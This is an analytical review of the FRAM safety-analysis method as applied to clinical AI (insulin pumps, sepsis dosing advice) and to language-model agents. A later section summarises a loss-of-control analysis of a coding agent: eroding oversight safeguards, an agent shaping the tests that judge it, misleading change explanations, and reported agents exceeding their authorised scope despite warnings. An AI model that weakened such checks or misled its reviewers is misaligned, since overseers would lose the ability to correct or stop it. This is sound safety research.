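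The last row includes a gain, since a barcode reader doesn't skip items under a heavy workload. The loss is easier to overlook, because a second nurse doing the check also sees the patient and notices how her colleague is coping.

Sujan and colleagues (2020) propose that the pump should normally require an electronic order but allow a manual override, then remind the doctor to complete the order. This preserves the useful practice of starting urgent drugs on a spoken order, but it leaves the pump with no order to check the dose against in the most urgent cases. A nurse could mishear a dose and override the pump, and a busy colleague might confirm only that the pump shows the number the nurse has just told her. On the unit today, two nurses are supposed to hear any spoken order for a high-risk drug. The pump could require both to enter the dose they heard before it accepts an override.

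An insulin pump that adjusts its own rate can hide a sign that a septic patient is getting worse. A patient who needs more and more insulin may have a worsening infection, and a nurse who has to raise the rate three times in a night is likely to notice. If the pump raises the rate itself, it damps the variation in blood sugar that would have alerted her, and the readings on the chart stay normal. She will learn of the rising need only if the pump also reports how much insulin it is using.

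### What the other two methods looked for

The project also used the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) and SMART, NHS Digital's hazard assessment approach. In SHERPA, the analyst divides a job into steps and considers which standard errors could happen at each, such as skipping the step or doing the right thing to the wrong object. For the step of checking the access site, the analyst would list a nurse failing to notice an infection. The analyst has less reason to list a nurse who notices the infection but uses the site anyway to avoid delaying a vital drug, and would count this as an error if it were listed. A hazard assessment normally starts from a harm, such as an insulin overdose, and also has no obvious place to record the benefit of bending a rule.

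The FRAM analysis recorded both the adjustment and the reason for it, and showed what the adjustment requires of other functions. But the comparison with SHERPA was not a fair test of the two methods, because Furniss and colleagues deliberately left ordinary failures out of the FRAM analysis. The findings differed partly because the team used the methods for different purposes.

The 2020 paper by Sujan and colleagues, which used task analysis, SHERPA and interviews with ten further clinicians, also reports the habit of giving drugs before the prescription. Clinicians will apparently describe such a habit without a FRAM diagram in front of them, but two of the researchers had already run the FRAM workshops and so may have known what to ask.

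### What people expected of the pump

Between May and November 2019, Sujan and colleagues interviewed four former intensive-care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators or standards specialists about the planned pump. None of them had used one, so the interviews are evidence of their hopes and worries.

The four patients were broadly positive, partly because they trusted the NHS to choose safe equipment. All of them also valued the company of nurses, and one said he or she would "still need a little human" even if the machines were doing well.

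Staff disagreed about whether the pump would save time. Several participants expected it to free nurses for other care. One intensive-care nurse thought it would save only seconds, because she adjusts pumps while assessing the patient. Adjusting the pump also gives her a fresh impression of the patient, as taking vital signs does on the night ward. Hospitals could settle the disagreement by timing nurses, but the timings would not account for that impression.

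Staff also feared losing skills they would need if the pump failed, and being blamed for its mistakes. One nurse asked whether, if a patient died, it would be enough to say that the pump hadn't alerted her. Another member of staff asked when the pump should alert someone that it was failing to control a patient's blood sugar. If the level stayed high at four millilitres of insulin an hour, should the pump increase the rate to six, eight or twelve before calling someone?

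Developers and regulators were calmer. One participant estimated that about 80% of what the industry already does for medical devices would apply to AI, leaving perhaps 20% for new standards. The main gap was how to handle a pump that keeps learning after approval. One suggestion was to agree with the regulator in advance how far the pump may change, and to require a new approval only beyond that. Another was to lock the algorithm and release tested updates, which would let a hospital know when the pump's behaviour could have changed.

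The project made six recommendations:

- Developers should consider how the pump affects patients and their relationship with clinicians.
- Training should keep clinicians' core skills alive and teach them the limits of AI.
- Hospitals should consider new specialist roles for AI.
- Analysts should assess hazards across the whole clinical pathway.
- Developers should design for clinicians' awareness of the situation, for handovers, and for human performance variability.
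- Regulators should promote existing good practice and build one governance framework for health AI.

The advice on performance variability draws most on FRAM. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* adds more specific requirements, including manual override, rules for when the pump raises an alert, and a gradual introduction starting with low-risk uses. Some of these requirements work against the reason for buying a pump, since nurses who regularly set infusions by hand to stay in practice lose some of the time it saves. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data* reports that a draft British standard on health AI links to a white paper based on the York programme's work. That gives the ideas influence, but no hospital had tested them on a learning pump.

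### Doctors with an unsafe adviser

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how doctors respond to dangerous AI advice on treating sepsis. Nobody knows the best dose of fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. An earlier dosing algorithm had looked good on past records, but critics said it had apparently learned not to treat the sickest patients.

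Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI. For each patient, the doctor first prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. The doctor then saw the AI's recommendation, prescribed again, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and made two of the six that each doctor saw unsafe, with far too much or too little fluid, vasopressor or both.

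| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |

The abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe advice, but this figure includes cases where doctors would have let the advice run and only asked for another opinion. Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. They asked for help with about seven of the 13 they would have let run, which is close to the 57% rate across all unsafe trials. The doctors who most needed a second opinion were therefore no more likely to ask for one, though 13 cases are too few to be sure. Juniors asked far more often than seniors, 70% against 28%, which brought the two groups roughly level, with juniors stopping or escalating 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

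These results look better than those of the nursing students who followed misleading predictions, but several differences between the studies could explain this. These participants were specialists, the bad advice was extreme, and each doctor had committed to a dose before seeing the advice. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients during treatment.

Bad advice was also common in the experiment, making up one in three recommendations. If a real adviser were unsafe once in 100 times and doctors behaved as they did here, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of their interventions would prevent an unsafe dose. Stopping safe advice may do little harm when the doctor's own dose is just as good. But doctors who see bad advice so rarely would probably become less watchful and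 stop less than 83% of it. Sujan and colleagues' 2020 paper cites a study in which drivers who had been told about an automated car's limits were mostly reading or on their phones within a week.

Half of the doctors (19) had usable eye-tracking data. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. The explanations therefore seem to have been little use as a safeguard, and doctors must have recognised bad advice mainly by comparing it with what they already thought.

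### The nurse who argued back

A member of the research team played the bedside nurse and gave only scripted answers. In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the recommendation. Doctors kept their decision in 95% of these 38 trials, but two junior doctors who had wanted to stop an unsafe recommendation let it run. With so few trials, the true rate of changed decisions could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%.

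In FRAM's terms, the nurse could amplify the AI's error but had no chance to damp it. On the unit that Furniss and colleagues modelled, a nurse might challenge a doctor about an odd prescription. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose within reasonable limits. The simulation therefore left out the person who would normally control the drug minute by minute. Real nurses might catch some of the 17% that doctors let through, but they might also defer to the screen, as the two juniors deferred to the nurse.

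The doctors had no time pressure and made one decision per patient. A better test of the whole team would use real intensive-care nurses, give them their usual control over the dose, and interrupt everyone.

### In working hospitals

A clinical tool that performs well on past records may not perform well on a ward. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but worsened patient outcomes when a hospital used it. The CONCERN trial, which also measured patient outcomes, had a better result. Neither result shows which adjustments by staff affected the outcomes.

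*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found safety concerns in 31 of 140 studies, such as clinicians accepting wrong suggestions under time pressure. Few raised the loss of skills or the difficulty of taking over from a machine, both of which staff in Derby had worried about in 2019. None of the research had systematically tested these effects as they developed.

Evidence from conventional smart pumps offers a partial check on the infusion project. HSIB (2020), then England's investigator of patient-safety incidents, examined three fentanyl overdoses that a smart pump had delivered at one NHS trust. Staff noticed quickly and the patients came to no harm. These pumps did not use machine learning, but the cases show why a hospital should keep someone near the bed who knows how the patient should look.

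Learning pumps still seem some way off. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, report that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to patients' electronic records. A pump that adjusts insulin safely would need that connection to detect when a patient has started steroids or stopped being fed.

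AI that writes clinical notes is closer to everyday use, and FRAM suggests asking what writing a note does for clinicians besides producing the note. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a senior doctor called writing notes painful but said it helped "to crystallize my thinking". If so, the software would produce the note without giving the doctor the understanding that comes from writing it. These interviews record opinions, as does *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence and the Association Between Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), in which nurses thought automating routine tasks could leave more time for patients.

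The UK's AI Airlock programme has begun testing health AI in simulated, virtual and real-world settings, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. A hospital could run its own small test of the notes by asking doctors, on days with and without the software, to state each patient's main problem and plan from memory before the evening handover. A colleague who doesn't know whether the software was in use that day could then compare the answers with the record.

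## Can language-model agents be modelled as adaptive performers?

An AI scribe writes a note and leaves the next step to a doctor, whereas a language-model agent also takes the next step. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an agent as a model in a loop that plans, calls software tools, observes the results and acts again. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and one of the tests cannot run because a file is missing, the agent may write a substitute file, skip the test, or stop and ask. No procedure specifies what to do, so its choice resembles the adjustment a nurse makes when she writes readings on paper on a busy night.

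A language-model agent fits FRAM's account of human functions better than its assumption that technology hardly varies. But the reasons people's adjustments usually succeed apply only partly to agents, and FRAM also assumes that whoever does the work intends it to go well. The main FRAM study of an agent deals more with how a company adjusts to its agents than with how the agents adjust.

### Why people's adjustments usually work

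Hollnagel thinks people's approximate adjustments are seldom a problem, because people mostly know what to expect and can compensate. The *FRAM 2009 minutes* (2009), notes from a meeting on the method, list social factors and ingenuity among the sources of variability. A language-model agent also works with a limited budget and vague instructions, so its adjustments will be approximate too. Whether they are good enough depends on its goals, its memory, what it learns from outcomes, and whether it can tell when a task is beyond its abilities.

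Besides following her instructions, a nurse wants the patient to recover, and she knows what her colleagues would think of a reckless shortcut. An agent gets its goals from its training and from the developer's prompt, which may be a single line that sets no limits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci and colleagues lists a tendency to be "helpful" at the expense of caution among the sources of a coding agent's variability. It also notes that agents lack the social accountability and situational awareness that restrain people.

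The nurse also remembers last week, and she may hear the next day that her patient got worse. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that an agent's record of its own decisions and observations is often short-lived and unstructured, and that most agents have no way to build up experience. Much of their learning happens when a company trains a new model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this has worked so well for software because a program can check the code and errors show up quickly, which gives the training a clear signal. An agent on a hospital ward would seldom get such a clear signal.

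The same report calls agents' abilities "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and much weaker in others. Colleagues can usually predict from a nurse's work on one task how well she will do a similar one. This prediction is less reliable for an agent, and so is the assumption that it will ask for help at the right moment.

Agents resemble people in how much their work varies. *The Token Not Taken* traces much of the variation to the way a model generates text, and shows that the agent loop can turn a small difference into a different course of action. An agent may settle on a different repair depending on which file it opens first. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings, ran each task three times and found substantial differences between runs of the same agent. The agents did better when the experiment followed a direct, well-specified sequence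 than when they had to design several steps themselves.

*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of agents that repair software, concludes that the agents' results depend more on the information and controls around the model, and on recurring mistakes in the process, than on the choice of model. In FRAM's terms, much of the variability comes from the agent's resources and controls. Hollnagel similarly thinks that people's performance varies mainly with what they receive from others. This is a good reason to include an agent in a FRAM model instead of testing it alone.

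### Events outside the procedure

In a doctoral thesis at Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) tested how language models control a small production line. The model received a series of events, such as a sensor detecting a workpiece, and had to issue the next command. Of the 100 test cases, some followed the standard operating procedure and others involved surprises such as a missing part or a failed sensor. The reported percentages fit a split of 68 routine cases and 32 exceptions.

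| Model, without extra training | Routine cases correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 63% | 69% |

GPT-4o made no errors on routine work but got only about 13 of the 32 exceptions right, while a much smaller model got about 22. A company that tested these models only on routine work would have picked the wrong one for handling exceptions.

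In one case a conveyor would not move forward. The correct answer was to alert a supervisor, but a model ordered the belt to run backwards, and its stated reason was that this might clear a jam. A human operator might do the same after looking at the belt. The model had only the sensor reports and could not check whether somebody was reaching into the machine. The test counted any command other than the reference answer as wrong, so the 41% may include some reasonable improvisations. Nobody gave the test to human operators, whose answers would also sometimes have differed from the reference.

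Xia then trained the models on recorded pairs of events and commands, after which GPT-4o scored 100% on both kinds of case. This score is weak evidence that the models can adapt. The original paper, *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), mentions models learning from the dataset to perform "in-sample tasks", so the trained models may have seen some of the test cases before. Even if they had not, training on exceptions makes them routine. A fair test of adaptation would use kinds of surprises that were not in the training. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better, but Xia still thinks people must be able to intervene when safety is at stake.

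*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of humans with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game where players gathered apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more were left, and a tree disappeared permanently when someone took its last apple. A program that harvested greedily took part throughout. The researchers also removed apples at random one, two or three times per game. Each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removal, depending on the scenario, which gave nine scenarios in total. Only some groups could talk.

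The score compares a group's game with an undisturbed one:

ρ = (t + F × a + R × b) / (t + a + b)

Here t is the time before the disruption, a is the time from the disruption to the low point, and b is the time from the low point to the end. F and R are the group's results during a and b, as a share of the undisturbed level. If the disruption comes at step 100, the low point is at step 150 and the game ends at step 250, a group with F = 0.6 and R = 0.8 scores (100 + 30 + 80) / 250 = 0.84. The paper prints F and R as integrals, but then an undisturbed group would not score 1, so I have assumed that they are averages. The researchers calculated this score for the apples left, the surviving trees, how equally players shared the apples and how often they ate, and then combined the four scores.

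Human groups scored higher than the agents, and their scores stayed steady as the disruptions got worse, whether or not they could talk. The agents' scores fell sharply without communication. With communication, their scores held up in several of the intermediate scenarios and dropped steeply only when removals were both frequent and severe. After each scenario the agents answered twenty questions about what had happened and carried the lessons forward in memory, but the researchers saw no sign that this helped them. Unlike the people, the agents seem to have taken the last apple on a tree.

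All groups were scored against one shared baseline, so a group that leaves more apples on an undisturbed day gets a higher score even if disruptions affect it just as much. The gap between people and agents is therefore partly a difference in how they behave on undisturbed days. That difference doesn't explain why the agents got worse as the disruptions increased. The agents may also have done worse because they received the scene as a written description and because GPT-4 was already an old model in 2025. The scenarios ran from easy to hard, so the growing difficulty could have hidden some learning.

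### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. They were worried about loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a generic one, which they put together from AI developers' public documents, current laws and published research. Their model has four foreground and two background functions:

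| Function | Performed by | How the output varies |
|---|---|---|
| To develop software using an AI agent | Developer | Prompts range from precise to terse, and approvals from careful to automatic |
| To generate and execute code changes | Agent | Code ranges from correct to subtly wrong, and the agent's explanation from accurate to misleading |
| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer | Tests catch known problems, and human review ranges from thorough to cursory |
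| To monitor agent activity | Monitoring software, analysts | Risk scores can be wrong or late |
| To provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Assumed stable |
| To set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers | Assumed stable for a single task |

They then asked what would happen if several functions were at the acceptable end of their range at once, and described four patterns.

In the first, the safeguards loosen together. The policy function controls all four foreground functions. Over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Nobody updates the review requirements as the volume of code grows, or the agent's instructions after a new model arrives. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and false alerts, and they all weaken the safeguards. Suppose three independent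 checks each miss one problem in ten, and so together miss one in a thousand. If each comes to miss two in ten, together they miss eight in a thousand. Each team would see its own misses double, but not that eight times as many problems were getting past all three checks.

The second pattern is the mismatch after a model upgrade. Carlucci and colleagues think this could arise if the company lets staff use a new model before it has finished testing the model or has adapted the monitors.

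The third comes from a loop in the diagram. The agent writes code, the developer submits it, the company merges it, and the agent reads the merged code as background for its next task. After some months, many of the tests and much of the documentation reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it will share it. This loop also makes the model nonlinear by Leveson's stricter standard, which the night ward's model did not meet.

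The fourth concerns the human reviewer, who sees the agent's explanation alongside the code. A reviewer who reads "removed a redundant check" is likely to confirm that the check is gone and less likely to ask whether it was redundant. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test for this effect by showing some reviewers the code first and the explanation afterwards.

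They dropped two other patterns. One, in which information leaked through side effects of the agent's ordinary work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be normal software quality management. FRAM studies rarely report such failures, and reporting them here makes the remaining four patterns somewhat more credible.

### What the control-based methods found

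The study also used two methods based on control theory. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a description of a planned system assigns every control to someone and gives that person the necessary feedback. The analysis found about 50 gaps in the published safety frameworks. For four controls, including the authority to pause or restrict a model, the documents named nobody in charge. Four others, such as the restrictions on what an agent may run, had someone to enforce the rules but nobody to write and revise them. The documents also named an officer who may widen a model's use early, but no one who may narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that these are gaps in the public record, and that companies may have filled them internally.

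The STPA had three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer, and the agent itself. One unsafe command was to stop the agent only after it had done damage, because approval took too long or the warning sat in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues regard FRAM's patterns as different in kind from these findings, because the patterns describe how a well-designed structure can wear down. I think the difference is smaller, since the hazards they list for each pattern were all already in the STPA analysis. These include safeguards that do not match the model's abilities and an AI that influences the criteria for judging it. The STPA scenarios also include people who trust the agent too much and people who get used to warnings. So the FRAM analysis added new routes to known hazards. The first pattern is the most useful, because an STPA analyst who examines one command at a time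 has little reason to ask whether several safeguards will weaken in the same year. It also shows a consequence of the STECA gap, since rules that nobody maintains tend to drift.

The analysis relied entirely on documents, although FRAM is meant to model work-as-done. Nobody watched a developer approve an agent's steps or asked an analyst which monitoring rules were no longer in place. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different model. They also used a language model to suggest couplings and candidate patterns for the FRAM analysis and to write about 250 STPA scenarios. They checked the scenarios, and a second copy of the model sorted them into about thirty types. They therefore call the results candidates, not a complete list. Their concern about the blind spots of AI reviewers also applies to their own use of a language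 model.

### Does review loosen as agents write more?

Data from one company allow a check on part of the first pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, though the paper's most careful estimate attributes an increase of about 50% to AI. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

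| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

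This fits the prediction that a growing volume of code would wear down human review. But Carlucci and colleagues imagined that the rules would stay the same while the work grew, whereas this company changed its rules late in the study, when it began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An outsider could have seen that change in a policy document, which would not show that a reviewer had stopped writing comments.

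He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They warn that these measures miss defects that surface later and code that has become hard to maintain. The results are consistent with the first pattern, which predicts a shrinking margin of safety rather than immediate damage. This makes the pattern hard to refute unless someone says in advance how long the damage should take to appear.

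There is weak evidence against the fourth pattern. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers who simply accepted the agent's explanation would be unlikely to comment more or take longer. But the comparison depends on a label that the company applied for its own purposes, and the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the study could not measure.

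He and colleagues treat the company's gains as an upper bound because it had unlimited AI budgets and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that the loss of review is uneven. It examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 points lower. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, fell below 30%. Their rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50%, before such tools were in use.

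Neither study covers the other safeguards in the first pattern. To find out whether permissions, monitoring and review loosen together, someone would have to record all three at one company. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures for this, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the time from alert to intervention, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. They propose that companies publish summaries and show the details only to an auditor.

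### The assumption of good faith

Hollnagel writes that people intend an acceptable outcome when they act, and his principle that successes and failures have the same source depends on this assumption. It is not always true of people. For example, a FRAM model of a ward would be a poor way to find a nurse who was stealing drugs. Carlucci and colleagues say the assumption would also fail if their agent worked against the company, though none of their four patterns requires it to do so. Analysts can no longer take the assumption for granted, because reports in 2026 describe agents exceeding their authorised scope, including a developer's own account of consequential actions taken despite specific warnings.

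An agent can also cause trouble without bad faith, if its training has given it a slightly different aim from the developer's. Carlucci and colleagues count this among the ordinary sources of variability, but I am not sure it belongs there. A tired reviewer's errors vary in direction, and colleagues can absorb some of them, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong aim errs in the same direction every time, in every copy the company runs. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) makes the related point that language-model agents are not reliable stand-ins for human behaviour and values.

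STPA does not need to assume that the agent pursues its assigned task, because its analysts list unsafe commands whatever the reason for them. A FRAM analyst could at least make the assumption visible by giving the agent's function the precondition "agent pursues the assigned task". The FMV software would mark this precondition with a red ring until another function, such as testing each new model before developers may use it, had it as an output.

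## How reliable and valid are FRAM analyses?

Two analysts modelling the same agent might not think of the same preconditions. How far a hospital can trust a FRAM model depends on whether other analysts would produce a similar one, whether it describes the work correctly, and whether the method still works for a large system. Nobody seems to have measured how much FRAM analysts agree. The two most direct tests of their results were small, and neither favoured FRAM. Analysts have built models with hundreds of functions but have tested only a small part of them.

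### Do different analysts produce the same model?

Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, think that two people who model the same work are unlikely to get the same result, and that one person who models it twice might get different results. They attribute this to the freedom FRAM gives its users, since no standard sets a model's scope or level of detail. Demmer and colleagues similarly point to the lack of a standard way to collect the data. Hollnagel says in the *FRAM Handbook* (2018) that FRAM must be more detailed than most methods, but that detail evidently does not cover these choices.

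The usual way to check these arguments is to give several people the same task, or one person the same task twice. Grabbe and colleagues consider this test inappropriate for FRAM because the models would probably differ. They advise analysts to combine documents, interviews, observation and workshops instead. That may well improve a model, but it can't show whether analysts agree. Their position also fits badly with their view that a method cannot be valid unless it is reliable.

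Agreement would not be hard to calculate. Suppose two analysts model a ward with the same eight functions, so that 56 links from one function to another are possible. Each draws twelve links, and eight of these are the same. They agree about 48 of the 56 possible links, or 86%, but mostly because both left the same gaps. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

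Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.86, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each analyst had placed twelve links at random, 0.66. Kappa is therefore 0.58, which is only moderate. In practice the analysts would also choose different functions, and someone would have to match these before comparing the diagrams. Comparing conclusions may be fairer, because analysts with quite different diagrams can both conclude that late data entry is dangerous.

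Disagreement between analysts is acceptable when a FRAM model is a reflective account of a ward, but not when an engineer calculates from it. *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM* suggests that the method's openness to both uses may have contributed to its uneven adoption, and proposes a standard reporting tool. Literature reviews are better evidence of FRAM's popularity than of its accuracy. Grabbe and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Patriarca and others on how widely people have used and extended the method, but they found no formal test of its reliability or validity. *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviews how health care studies define and report the method's steps and support them with data.

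Analysts who use other methods also disagree with one another. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022) reports weak to moderate reliability and validity for three methods, including STPA but not FRAM.

### FRAM and STPA against a benchmark

McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, did include FRAM. Four analysts assessed the risks of a hypothetical manual task, each with a different method: FRAM, STPA and two others called Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. The researchers compared each result with a benchmark analysis and counted hits (H), misses (M), false alarms (FA) and correct rejections (CR). They combined the four counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the benchmark and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

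MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The coefficient matters because an analyst can raise the hit rate just by listing more. In this invented example, the benchmark accepts 40 of 100 possible risks:

| | Cautious analyst | Generous analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 30 | 70 |
| Hits | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| False alarms | 6 of 60 (10%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
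| MCC | 0.53 | 0.36 |

STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false-alarm rate and the highest coefficient of the four, so McCormack and colleagues recommend it for assessing manual tasks.

Each method had only one analyst, though, as in Demmer and colleagues' comparison. If the four methods were equally good and only the analysts differed, STPA would still come first one time in four. A hypothetical task also suits FRAM poorly, because there are no workers to interview or watch. And if the benchmark listed single risks, a FRAM analyst would get no credit for finding a dangerous combination of individually harmless ones. The result is still a reason to doubt that FRAM finds more hazards than STPA, because no comparison with a benchmark has found that it does.

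### Forty drivers in a simulator

Most researchers who check a FRAM model ask experts whether it looks right. Grabbe and colleagues returned to the overtaking model, which has 285 functions, to test whether it makes accurate predictions. If it does, a change in one function's output should change the outputs of the functions it links to, but not those of unlinked functions.

Forty people each drove the overtaking scenario nine times. Half of them had a countdown on the windscreen that pressed them to overtake early.

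| | Dry road | Truck in front | Fog and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 drive | 1 drive | 1 drive |
| Vehicle in front brakes, accelerates and weaves | 1 drive | 1 drive | 1 drive |
| Oncoming cars at 120 km/h, not 100 | 1 drive | 1 drive | 1 drive |

Like McCormack and colleagues, the researchers counted hits and false alarms, in this case for predicted effects on the overtaking driver. They concluded that the model had limited predictive validity and would not apply to other conditions without changes. They considered the procedure better for calibrating a FRAM model than for validating it.

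This is the most serious attempt to test a FRAM model, and the researchers reported a disappointing result for their own model. But the test was harsh in treating a link as invalid if they observed no effect, because FRAM assumes that people will absorb some variation. A driver who sees the car ahead weaving may concentrate harder and keep his lane as steadily as before. The link between the two functions is then real, but the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm.

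The test also left out functional resonance, because the researchers disturbed either the vehicle in front or the oncoming cars, never both in one drive. Drives with both disturbed would have shown whether the combined effect on drivers was greater than the sum of the separate effects.

### Is resonance only a metaphor?

Critics can fairly say that "resonance" names no measured mechanism. In physics it does. If a force of strength F pushes a swing of mass m at frequency ω, the swing settles into movements of size

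A = F / (m √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (γω)²))

where ω₀ is the swing's natural frequency and γ is its friction. Anyone can let the swing go, time it, and predict which pushes will build up. FRAM has no counterpart to ω₀.

Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, warn that metaphors in safety work can make different things look alike, but they judge FRAM's metaphor very appropriate for accidents in organisations. However, they think its diagrams may not help people understand how an accident unfolds.

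The metaphor would do less harm if analysts attached a quantity to it. For the ward's three delays, this could be

R = D(all three) − (D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

where D is how much later the response team sets off. On the bad night, R was 65 − (20 + 20 + 10) = 15 minutes. Statisticians call this an interaction. A hospital could estimate it from records of ordinary and bad nights, and R could turn out to be zero.

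Without such a quantity, FRAM can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If each of the 14 foreground functions in McNab and colleagues' model of sepsis care varied noticeably on 30% of days, independently of the others, at least three would vary on about 84% of days. An investigator who found three varying on the day of an accident would therefore learn very little without knowing whether the same three also varied together on days without one. Most of the accident studies don't make this comparison.

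### Hundreds of functions and months of work

Grabbe and colleagues changed only two functions because they considered testing all 210 foreground functions "practically impossible". Each drive covered 4.5 kilometres, which takes about three and a half minutes at 80 km/h. Changing each function once would take every participant about twelve hours, even if they drove only on a dry road. Resonance requires a combination of functions, and 210 functions form about 22,000 pairs and 1.5 million sets of three. Most of these can be ignored because no path connects the functions, but someone has to decide which. Four foreground functions on the night ward form only four sets of three, so an analyst can consider them all.

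Model checking and grouping functions make large models easier to handle, but neither shows that the couplings are right, and each coupling is based on what somebody saw or said.

That information can take a long time to gather. The infusion study took nine months of roughly monthly meetings, while Clay-Williams and colleagues thought a hospital could check a guideline in less than a day. Researchers rarely report what they learned in the extra months that they would have missed in a day, so a hospital has little basis for deciding how much time to spend.

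### The defence that FRAM only asks questions

Hollnagel's claim that FRAM has no built-in model is also a defence of the method, because it implies that only a particular model built with FRAM can be wrong. Grabbe and colleagues partly agree, because they think researchers can validate only an instantiation.

A related defence is that FRAM was meant to help people ask better questions about their work, not to predict. Grabbe and colleagues cite a distinction by Annett that supports this. A method for understanding work may need only a sound theory and users who find it credible, while a method for measuring or forecasting must also predict correctly. Grabbe and colleagues think FRAM is used for both purposes.

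The defence works for the meetings about intensive-care guidelines, where the diagram gave clinicians something to debate, but not for a ranking of which driving functions are riskiest or a claim that one kind of alert will let a driver recover sooner. It also does not exempt FRAM from testing, because researchers can check whether its questions draw out more information than an experienced interviewer's. Grabbe and colleagues count FRAM's credibility among its users in favour of its validity, but that is weak support by itself, because people can trust a method for years without learning how often it misleads them.

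### Language models as FRAM analysts

If much of the effort goes into building a first model, software might reduce it. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton tried two free chatbots in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (published online in October 2024). They asked Google Bard to model emergency CT scans in an English hospital, from the request to the radiologist's report.

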